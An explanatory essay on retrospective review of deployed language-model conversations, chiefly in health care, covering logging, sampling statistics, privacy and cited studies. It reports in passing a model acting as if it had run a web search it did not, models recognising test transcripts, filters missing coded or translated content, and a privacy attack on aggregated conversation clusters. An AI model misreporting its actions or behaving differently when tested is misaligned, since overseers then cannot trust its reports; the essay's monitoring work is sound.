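# Reviewing deployed language-model conversations after the fact as a method of safety monitoring

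## What retrospective review of deployed conversations is

Retrospective review is a method of safety monitoring in which people read stored conversations between real users and a language model and judge whether the answers were safe. The reviewers are usually clinicians, because most of the published work concerns clinics, mental-health apps and the health questions that people put to general chatbots. They judge the whole deployed system, meaning the language model, its prompt, the data feeds, the filters, the interface and any human steps involved. The operator learns from a review roughly how often the system goes wrong in ordinary use and which particular faults to repair.

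In an invented case, a nurse sees a feverish two-year-old who weighs 12 kilograms. The clinic's scale reports in pounds, and its software passes the number 26, without a unit, to a language-model assistant. The assistant treats the number as kilograms and recommends 390 milligrams of paracetamol every six hours, about double the usual dose for a child of that size. Nobody complains, but five weeks later a doctor reading a sample of old consultations notices that the dose does not fit the child's age and marks the answer as unsafe.

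### From record to repair

The doctor could catch the error only because the clinic had kept a record of what the nurse entered, what text reached the model and what the assistant replied. A clinic can't pay doctors to read every record, so it draws a sample. The full set of conversations it draws from is called the sampling frame, and the results apply only to that set. If the clinic leaves out the night shift, it learns nothing about conversations on that shift. Where unsafe answers are rare, an organisation often adds a screen, an automatic step that flags conversations for human review. A screen can be a trained classifier or a model judge, which is a language model prompted to rate or label another model's conversations.

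Clinicians then rate each selected conversation against written questions, such as whether the advice could harm the patient and how badly. Ideally, two clinicians review each conversation independently. Inter-rater agreement is how often they give the same judgement, and researchers often report it as kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If the two disagree, a third reviewer or a consensus meeting decides the rating, a step called adjudication.

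After confirming an error, reviewers still need to find its cause. In the invented case, the log shows that the model did correct arithmetic on a number that had lost its unit, though the doctor might well blame the model. Engineers can check this by replay, which means running the logged input again with one component changed, here with "lb" restored, to see whether the error persists. If the dose now comes out right, the fault lies in a pipeline component, meaning any part of the deployed system other than the language model. If the clinic also had a dose filter that compared every dose with the adult maximum, the filter would have let 390 milligrams through. Reviewers call such a case an end-to-end failure because every safeguard failed to protect the user.

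The last step is to fix the problems the review found. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a vendor's account of its own system, describes how reviewers read transcripts, escalation logs and incident reports, and how the company then changes its safety checks and its rules for handing a call to a human. The clinic would repair the data feed, tighten the filter and draw a new sample some weeks later.

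### What other methods can and cannot settle

Most of what we know about the safety of language models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with agreed answers or a scoring guide. A developer can run a benchmark before release and again on every new version, without putting patients at risk. But benchmark questions are well written, so they don't test how a model handles the incomplete messages that users may send. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. When the researchers gave the models a whole scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the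 researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed.

Simulated patients, which are language models prompted to play the user, scored higher than the human participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the human ones. The human participants were also acting, and Reiter points out in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that real patients care far more about the answer and bring their own preconceptions.

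A model may also recognise a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, used a detector built on GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. The detector labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from conventional test suites as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. If models behave differently when they detect a test, their scores on such suites will be a misleading guide to their behaviour in real use.

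Live filters work on real traffic and, unlike a review, can stop a harmful answer before the user reads it. But a filter has to decide at once, and its log lists only what it caught. Reading the conversations it let through reveals what it missed. User complaints also miss errors. The nurse in the invented case had no reason to complain, since she did not know the dose was wrong. Public collections of chatbot incidents show what can happen, Reiter notes, but most people have never heard of them, so nobody can turn their entries into a rate. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google staff, likewise holds that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to suffice on their own.

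Finding out whether patients end up better off takes a randomised trial. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one from 16 Kenyan clinics. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians, to work with or without an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. Health ministries want this kind of result, but with 9,691 patients the trial could not detect rare severe harms. Simulations by Sam Waton and Jishnu Das, which the trial's report cites, indicated that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also tested only one version of one model, and newer versions may already be better.

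Studies in Kenya have produced all three kinds of evidence. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) reports physicians' ratings of answers to 507 written cases. On the extent of possible harm, with higher scores meaning safer answers, the models scored 4.29 to 4.68 out of 5 and a group of mostly early-career doctors scored 3.16. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective review in the clinics where the trial later took place, found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of consultations. The trial found no detectable effect on treatment failure at two weeks. The studies used different models and versions, but the results would be compatible even if they had used the same one. Clinicians decide what to do with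 the advice, so an assistant can write safer answers than a junior doctor and sometimes give harmful advice without changing the rate of treatment failure.

### Why read real conversations, and the objection to it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the phrase "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's test results before release and its behaviour afterwards. One reason it gives is that test designers cannot foresee every way of failing. Users' language, for example, can be hard for them to predict. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the mental-health app Ash led by an employee of its maker, describes a user who had set up a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close it was. When the user later wrote only in the code, the app's live classifier did not react, although the conversational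 model understood and offered crisis resources.

Test authors also miss local context. Reviewers in the Kenyan clinics found that the assistant had expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision", and had treated an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

Retrospective review can also take into account what the user said in earlier conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A model judge scored health conversations twice, first alone and then alongside what the user had disclosed earlier. About a quarter of the conversations it first rated low-risk were rated high-risk on the second pass. The judge was not a clinician, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. Still,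 a fitness plan that is harmless for most people can be dangerous for someone recovering from surgery, and a test prompt without the user's history cannot reveal that danger.

I think rare failures are the strongest argument for reviewing deployed conversations, especially when the argument is made with numbers. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release by having it answer the latest message in conversations users had with its predecessor. For one behaviour, using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The rate in real traffic was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The method was far closer to real use than any benchmark, yet OpenAI found the error only because it measured again after release. The real rate is still only about one conversation in 2,800, so a test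 set of 500 ordinary prompts would probably contain no cases.

The main objection to retrospective review is that it comes too late. By the time the doctor reads the consultation, the child may have been living with the consequences for five weeks. That is a good reason to keep testing before release and filtering during use, but the records are still worth reading, since an undiscovered fault in a data feed goes on producing double doses. A review also lacks a control group, so even one that finds few errors has not shown that the tool helps anyone. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their Kenyan review. They had no comparable consultations without the assistant, and clinicians may have turned to it for harder cases, so they cannot tell from the 7.8% figure whether patients fared better or worse because of it.

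### The comparison with drug monitoring

Medicine has long done something similar through pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs after approval. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) explains that studies before approval generally enrol no more than 3,000 people and tend to leave out the youngest, the oldest and those with several illnesses, so rare reactions surface only once the wider population takes the drug. Patients, clinicians and manufacturers then report suspected reactions to central databases, and manufacturers produce periodic safety reports. To test whether the drug caused a reaction, doctors may stop it, or give it again, and watch what happens. Balendran and colleagues propose counterparts to each of these practices for AI systems. To find the cause of an error, for example, engineers would reproduce it and remove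 components one by one.

Conversation logs have one advantage over drug monitoring, which depends heavily on someone suspecting that a drug caused harm and reporting it. An operator with complete logs can draw a random sample of all conversations, including those that nobody suspected of causing harm.

The comparison fails in one respect, because a tablet stays the same after approval while a deployed language model can change. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* describes health models as probabilistic, continuously updated and dependent on the course of the dialogue, and argues that borrowed monitoring methods need to be adapted to these properties. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of a single ChatGPT model than between that model and its successor, though OpenAI was also changing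 system prompts and other settings during that time. Users don't see any of these changes. Even a careful review of conversations may therefore be out of date within a few months.

The other weak point is that developers may have no duty to monitor or report harm. Britain and many other countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines and medical devices, but Reiter, writing in April 2026, found no comparable requirement for chatbots. In Kenya, the medical device regulator decided that the assistant in the trial fell outside its scope. Agweyu and colleagues' review calls for continuous monitoring to be standard practice but doubts that developers will do it unless a regulator requires it. The published record partly supports this view. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for studies of clinical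 AI after development and included only 18, with the direct evidence from live use weighted towards radiology. They did not search preprints, where much of the work on language models appears first.

### The basic measures

Suppose an organisation holds 10,000 conversations, of which 10 are truly unsafe. The base rate, the share of all conversations that have the problem, is 1 in 1,000. A screen goes over all of them, with this result:

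| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe conversations that the screen flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of safe conversations that it does not flag, here 9,890 of 9,990, or 99%. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation wants to know the positive predictive value, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe. Although sensitivity and specificity are both high, that share is only 9 of 109, or 8.3%.

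The reason is that 1% of a very large group outnumbers 90% of a very small one. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Here that gives 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999) = 0.083. Perfect sensitivity would raise this only to 9.1% (10 true alarms out of 110). A higher base rate helps much more. If 1 conversation in 100 were unsafe, 48% of the same screen's alarms would be correct. The Ash audit's result was close to this, with 6 true positives among 11 flagged conversations at a base rate of 1% and a specificity of 99.2%.

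Whether 8.3% is bad depends on what the flags are used for. They save clinicians a lot of work, because reading 109 conversations instead of 10,000 is enough to find nine of the ten unsafe ones. But the number of flags should not be used as an estimate of risk, because an organisation that published it as its rate of unsafe conversations would report about eleven times the true rate.

Each of these percentages also needs a confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance in the sample could have moved the figure. The method used to calculate a 95% interval gives a range containing the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The specificity in the table is based on 9,990 conversations and has an interval of about 98.8% to 99.2%, while the sensitivity is based on only ten and has an interval of about 55% to almost 100%. The Ash screen caught all 6 cases, but the lower end of its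 interval was still 54.1%.

Filling in the table also requires knowing the correct label for all 10,000 conversations. In practice, clinicians determine the labels by reading the conversations. If they read only the flagged ones, they don't know how many of the 9,891 unflagged conversations should have been flagged, and they can estimate that number only by also reading a random sample of the unflagged ones.

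## How reviewers obtain conversations and what the records leave out

Reviewers can judge only what the records contain. In the invented case of the feverish child, the doctor could trace the double dose to a missing unit because the clinic had kept the number its scale sent, along with the nurse's words and the assistant's reply. Many collections of conversations contain only what the user wrote and what the assistant replied.

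### What a usable record holds

| Part of the record | What reviewers cannot settle without it |
|---|---|
| The user's text, including earlier turns | Whether the reply fitted what the user asked and had already disclosed |
| The full prompt the model received, with inserted data | Whether the model made a mistake or worked correctly from bad data |
| Model version and prompt version | Whether a later update has already removed the fault, or introduced it |
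| Retrieved documents | Whether the model misread a sound source or repeated a poor one |
| Filter decisions | Whether a safeguard judged wrongly or never ran |
| What the interface displayed, and when | Whether the user saw the answer in time to act on it |
| What the user did next | Whether anyone followed the advice |

Different pieces of software usually produce these parts, so each part needs an identifier that ties it to the same exchange. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) makes this point about AI applications in general. It also covers the reasoning that some models write before they answer. OpenAI's hosted interface hides that text from customers, while Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 return it. Kimi K3 also requires its earlier messages to be sent back in full, including the reasoning,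 so an operator that stored only the visible replies cannot faithfully replay a later turn.

The display field, which records whether the user saw a response, is easy to forget. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, and returns a green, yellow or red rating. Half the clinicians saw these ratings. For the other half, the tool ran in "shadow mode", which logged every response and displayed none. Without a display field, a reviewer would mistake thousands of those logged red alerts for warnings that clinicians had ignored. Even clinicians who had the tool did not see everything, because they had to acknowledge a pop-up for a red alert but could ignore the bell that marked a yellow one. Some clinicians also typed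 their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, too late for advice to change the prescription.

Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool, each with the notes before the advice, the advice itself and the final notes. These records show whether the clinician changed anything, but not why. Korom and colleagues point out that an unresolved red alert can mean that the clinician never saw it, didn't read it or disagreed with it. From 10 April 2025, the study's notes also lacked the patient's chief complaint, so the researchers dropped their ratings of history-taking from that date on.

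Public collections record even less. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains one million conversations, each with an identifier, the model's name, the text, a language tag and the output of a moderation tool. A clinician could spot a dangerous dose in the text but could not tell what the user did in response. *ShareChat* (2025) found that standard logs often omit the source links and reasoning that users saw, and recovered them by collecting 142,808 conversations that users had shared through public links.

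### Getting hold of the conversations

Reviewers can get conversations most directly from the operator's own logs. Staff choose a period, extract the exchanges, remove identifying details and pass the rest to reviewers. Penda's clinical leaders could look up the inputs, outputs and final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day. An organisation that rents a model has to check who keeps the log, because some contracts specify "zero data retention", under which the vendor stores no conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a variant in which the data needed to detect misuse is kept in cloud storage that the customer controls. A hospital with either arrangement can't count on the vendor for a copy and needs to plan its own log before deployment.

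Clinics can also use a replica of the electronic health record, a copy of the database that reviewers can query without affecting live care. Reviewers select the visits in which the assistant ran, match each visit to the assistant's log by visit number and time, and add the test results, diagnosis and prescriptions, which show what the user did next. But the replica can mislead reviewers if it holds only the latest state of each record. If a nurse corrected a child's weight after reading the advice, reviewers would see the right weight beside the wrong dose and blame the model, even though it had been given the wrong weight.

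A third route is to ask users for permission. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that always records usage figures and any ratings users give, but forwards prompt text only for users who opt in. Users are asked during a guided tour, with no answer preselected, and can change their choice later. Because the platform records ratings either way, reviewers could compare those from users who opted in with those from users who refused and get some idea of how the two groups differ.

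Researchers can bypass the operator if users donate their chat histories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited ChatGPT users through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. Participants downloaded their complete histories with ChatGPT's built-in export and ran a script on their own computers that removed names, email addresses and similar details. They then uploaded the file, along with their age and gender, and received a payment based on the local minimum wage. The files identified the model that had served each conversation. Other groups have collected exports in Europe and the United States, some by relying on people's right to their own data under European privacy law. Because donation doesn't require the operator's permission, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella propose it as a prototype for monitoring chatbots after release.

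### Analysis that shows staff only aggregates

General chatbots handle far more conversations than people could read, and most users never agreed to have strangers read theirs. Several companies therefore use models to analyze the conversations and show staff only totals. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) is the best documented of these systems.

Suppose a parent asks Claude how much paracetamol to give a toddler. A model, instructed to leave out anything private, first extracts "facets", which are short answers to fixed questions about the conversation. For the question of what the user wants, it might write "asks for a dose of children's fever medicine". Clio then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together, and uses the k-means algorithm to group the answers into clusters. It then discards clusters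 with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details. Finally, a model removes any cluster whose summary still reveals something private. The analyst sees a line such as "advise parents on medicine doses for children" with a number beside it.

Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics to the right category. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. But Clio's first step dropped the question of whether the parent got the right dose, unless someone had made it a facet, and then the answer would be a model's opinion that no clinician could check. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour and cannot show what people do after the conversation.

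When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations, which is true of the aggregate studies but not of the safety work. For these investigations, Anthropic compared a model's rating of how worrying each cluster was with how often the live filters had flagged it. The filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. A health operator could use the same comparison to decide which conversations its clinicians should read first.

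### What operators have published with these tools

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. A tool called Privacy Filter removed personal details, models sorted the messages into categories, and no researcher read any of them. The models placed 1.9% of messages under relationships and personal reflection, which would be about 50 million a day at the June 2025 volume of 2.6 billion. The study does not report how safe the replies were. Microsoft used a similar procedure for *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Bing Copilot. Automatic filters removed identifiers before the researchers received the data, the researchers analysed only the output of classifiers, and every published figure covers more than 200 users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite another 2026 study, by Costa-Gomes and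 colleagues, of more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot. About one in five concerned the person's own symptoms or conditions, but the researchers left safety for later work.

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and opened it to outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved people giving Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. The teams saw only clusters and totals, so they could not check whether conversations had been sorted wrongly because of a badly worded question. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose text they could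 read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. Cluster titles then exaggerate the problem, for example by labelling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". The published accuracy figures come from questions about topics, and nobody had validated questions about the model's behaviour in the same way. Anthropic recommends always offering a "nothing notable" answer and strongly advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is. An operator that wants to know how often answers are unsafe therefore still needs people to read conversations.

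### Removing identities, and how often it fails

Someone has to remove identifying details before reviewers read the text. Penda trained its clinicians to keep identifiers out of their free-text notes, and its data team then checked the notes used in the study. The team found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000 notes and redacted them. That rate counts only the clinicians' lapses that the team noticed, and the number of identifiers left after redaction is unknown. The rate also can't be applied to chatbot conversations, because chatbot users have had no such training and may well be writing about their own families.

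Filters work best on details with a fixed format, such as the phone numbers, email addresses, postal codes and credit card numbers on Microsoft's list for Copilot. Matching such formats does not catch a user who mentions being the only midwife on a small island. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) tries to measure this wider risk by using a model to count the health identifiers in each of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and score the risk of re-identification from 1 to 5. Its categories include medical record numbers, stigmatised conditions and illnesses linked to where a person lives.

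Thorough redaction removes some clinically useful information. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that a patient lives at Nairobi's altitude may misjudge an oxygen reading. Penda removed dates of birth and specific places but kept patients' ages, and told the physicians who rated the notes that the visits had taken place in Kenya. Other reviews could likewise replace an identifying detail with the clinically useful part of it.

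Aggregates can also leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical chats as targets. An attacker who could add conversations to the data, and who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats and was almost never wrong. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access.

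For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to identify anyone from the published clusters, and they could not. Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but far too difficult for the reward, since random sampling would have to select them from a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues answer that opening the tool to more researchers gives outsiders a motive and inside knowledge of a study's design. The 65% is probably well above what an attacker could achieve against the live system, because the share of vulnerable chats fell as the researchers enlarged the dataset. Their result still shows that aggregation doesn't guarantee privacy, especially for a small health app, where a few planted conversations would be a larger share of the traffic.

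### Whose conversations are missing

Each route also leaves people out of the sampling frame. The effect on a measured rate is simple to write down:

overall rate = (share included × rate among those included) + (share left out × rate among those left out)

At Penda, patients had agreed to the general consent form in 40,745 of 52,409 eligible visits, or 77.7%. Suppose reviewers found unsafe advice in 5% of those visits. If the rate in the other 22.3% were double, the overall rate would be 6.1%. With no information about the other visits, the overall rate could be anywhere from 3.9% to 26.2%. The upper end is hardly plausible, but reviewers could not narrow the range by reading more of the visits with consent.

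When users choose whether to share their conversations for research, it is hard to know whether the resulting sample makes the system look safer or riskier than it is. People in acute distress may be the least willing to share, which would make the system look safer. People who trust the assistant may be more willing to share, and they may also tell it more and question it less, so their conversations could contain more risk.

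OpenAI's sample left out users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, users who were not logged in, deleted conversations and banned accounts. These exclusions are sensible for a study of how people use ChatGPT, but in a safety review they remove teenagers and may remove many of the conversations that people were ashamed of. Anthropic's pilot drew only on consumer plans, so it would miss conversations in any health app that uses Claude through Anthropic's API.

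Paid donors are a convenience sample, made up of people researchers could easily reach. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants lived in India and Pakistan and were mostly young and male, and only 754 of the 1,252 had any health conversations. All of them were willing to hand over a complete chat history for money. Publicly shared links are probably an even more selective sample, since people tend to publish conversations that are funny, impressive or alarming.

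A clinic log covers only the visits in which the tool ran. Clinicians had to press a button to run the first version of Penda's tool, and they did so in about 60% of visits. If they pressed it mainly when a case puzzled them, a review of that log would mostly show how the tool performed on hard cases. The later version ran automatically at set points in the visit, so the log no longer depended on clinicians choosing to use it. Penda's study still left out telemedicine, dental visits and routine checks on healthy babies.

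### Who may read them

The patients whose notes Penda used had signed a general form that allowed research on data without identifiers. A Kenyan ethics committee decided this was enough. Patients could withdraw until 15 days after the rollout ended, but none did. A panel of 108 physicians from around the world, 29 of them from Kenya, then read a sample of the notes. People who confide in a chatbot have usually signed nothing comparable, and their conversations can be more revealing than a clinical note. Tamkin and colleagues add that reading can distress the reviewers, and that users may lose trust in an assistant if they feel watched. Users who hold back symptoms for that reason would get worse advice.

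The argument for giving outsiders access to conversations is that companies choose what to publish. Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who says of company reports that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pooled 24,521 conversations, shared with consent, from seven earlier datasets. That is about a tenth of what each team in Anthropic's pilot had, and the conversations date from 2023 to 2025. Reiter objects that vendors treat usage data as commercially sensitive, and wants governments to require them to report safety problems. He also cites researchers in Denmark who searched psychiatric notes instead of chat logs and found 38 cases in which chatbot use had harmed a patient. Such a search finds only harm that a patient mentioned and a clinician wrote down.

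Anthropic's pilot partly answers these objections. The contracts let the researchers publish inconvenient findings, and Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. But Anthropic picked groups it already knew, ran every query itself and made the final decision on which data to share. It also found the process slow and expensive.

For safety review, a better compromise would be to let outside clinicians read de-identified conversations from consenting users inside the operator's secure storage, and to publish only the rates and a few altered examples. Far fewer people would see the text than if the operator released it, and the clinicians could still catch a wrong dose. But the operator should not choose the readers. In the Penda study, OpenAI supplied the model behind the tool, paid for the research, selected the physicians and took part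 in the analysis.

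## Choosing which conversations to review, and how many

Clinicians reviewing stored conversations can read only a sample of them. If every conversation in the sampling frame had a known chance of selection, however small, they can use the sample to estimate how often the system goes wrong across the whole frame. If staff picked conversations because they looked interesting or because a user complained, reviewers may learn a great deal about those conversations, but they can't use them to estimate the overall failure rate.

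### What to count

Reviewers first have to choose whether to count replies, conversations or users. Suppose 100 people each have ten conversations with a chatbot, and each conversation contains ten replies. Three replies are unsafe, all in the same conversation. The problem affects 0.03% of replies, 0.1% of conversations and 1% of users. All three figures are correct, so an operator could publish only the lowest.

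Published rates also differ depending on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For suicide, the figures were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, though these are not directly comparable because the message figure also counted implicit signs. A rate per user also depends on the period, since more users will have at least one such conversation in a month than in a week, even if the system hasn't changed.

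The unit of review should fit the harm. A wrong dose appears in a single reply, while a delusion that grows over weeks may be visible only in a user's whole history. Clinics usually count visits, but a visit can contain several answers. Agweyu and colleagues had 1,880 answers from 1,469 visits and judged only the first answer in each visit, so their 7.8% is the share of visits in which the first answer was potentially harmful. The share with any potentially harmful answer must be at least as high, but it is unknown because nobody rated the other 411 answers.

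Estimates can also be biased when reviewers sample messages but report a share of conversations. A message drawn at random is 100 times as likely to come from a conversation of 200 messages as from a conversation of two. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found that declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations, so sampling messages would overstate the share of conversations that contain either. Reviewers can avoid this by sampling conversations instead, or by weighting each sampled conversation by 1 divided by its number of messages.

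### Random samples and their precision

In a simple random sample, a computer draws conversations so that each one in the frame has the same chance. The share of unsafe conversations in the sample then estimates the share in the frame, give or take a margin:

margin = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) × D ÷ n]

Here p is the expected share, n is the number of conversations read, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% interval. D is the design effect, which adjusts for similarity between conversations from the same user or clinic and equals 1 when there is none.

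The Kenyan reviewers planned for 1,500 records. They calculated that this would be enough to measure a share as low as 2% to within 1 percentage point, with a design effect of 2. The sum is easy to reproduce. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.98 gives 0.0196, and doubling that and dividing by 1,500 gives 0.0000261. The square root is 0.0051, and 1.96 times that is 0.0100, or 1 point. To find the sample size from the margin, the same formula becomes:

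n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) × D ÷ margin²

This gives 1,506. Halving the margin to half a point would take four times as many records, about 6,000.

The size of the sampling frame hardly affects precision. A sample of 1,500 is about as precise for a million conversations as for 50,000, and a finite population correction is worthwhile only when reviewers read more than about a twentieth of the frame. A rule such as "review 5% of conversations" therefore makes little sense. A clinic with 2,000 conversations would review 100, which is too few to measure a rare problem, and the operator of a large chatbot would review far more than it needed to.

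A rate estimated from a sample describes only the set of conversations the sample was drawn from. Clinicians opened the Kenyan assistant in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations, and the review drew only on consultations in which they had asked for the most comprehensive of the assistant's four kinds of advice. If a health official applied the 7.8% rate to all 78,366 consultations, they would estimate about 6,100 harmful answers, but more than half of these would be in consultations where nobody had opened the assistant.

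A stratified sample divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each. Agweyu and colleagues used five age bands and took from each band its proper share of visits. That protects against an unlucky draw with hardly any children in it, but it leaves small groups small. Only 14 of the patients were 60 or older. None of the 14 received harmful advice, and the published interval for this group runs from 0% to 0%. The exact interval runs from 0% to about 23%, so the review shows almost nothing about older patients. A team that cared about them could have read 300 visits from each band instead. It would then have had to weight the results, because older patients would make up a fifth of the sample but only about 1% of the visits:

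overall rate = sum over all strata of (stratum's share of the frame × rate in that stratum)

### When reviewers find nothing unsafe

Reviewers who read 500 random conversations and find no unsafe ones have not shown that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n conversations turn out safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound is approximately:

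upper 95% bound = 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, recommends it for samples above 30. The guide also warns that a finding of zero depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same is true of conversations, because the rule holds only if clinicians recognise every unsafe answer. If they catch only 80% of them, the bound rises from 3 ÷ n to 3.75 ÷ n.

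The same reasoning gives the number of conversations that reviewers must read to have a good chance of meeting a rare failure. For a 95% chance of at least one case:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, this comes to 29,956, or about 30,000.

| Random conversations read | Upper bound if none is unsafe | Chance of meeting a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---:|---:|---:|
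| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

A clinician would need 2,500 hours to review 30,000 conversations at five minutes each. Finding one failure would still leave the failure rate very uncertain, because one in 30,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 5,400 to 1 in 1.2 million.

Some serious problems are rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for what they call disempowerment, such as leading users towards false beliefs or making value-laden decisions for them. The most common severe form, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

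### Several conversations from one user, or one clinic

Many people return to a chatbot again and again with the same problem. If a user with an eating disorder receives bad advice on Monday, she may well receive similar advice on Thursday, so the second conversation adds less information than a stranger's would. Reviewers who draw users first and then read m conversations from each can calculate the loss:

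D = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here r is the intra-user correlation, which is 0 if a user's conversations are no more alike than conversations from different users and 1 if they all receive the same rating. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the same formula for patients grouped in clusters. With five conversations from each of 300 users and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 1,500 conversations give about as much information as 680 independent ones. Reading one conversation from each of 1,500 users would avoid this loss, but reviewers would not see how a problem develops from one conversation to the next.

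When users have very long histories, the number of users limits how precisely reviewers can estimate how common a behaviour is. Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. If messages from the same person had a correlation of just 0.1, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 190 independent messages, and adding a million more messages from the same people would barely improve it.

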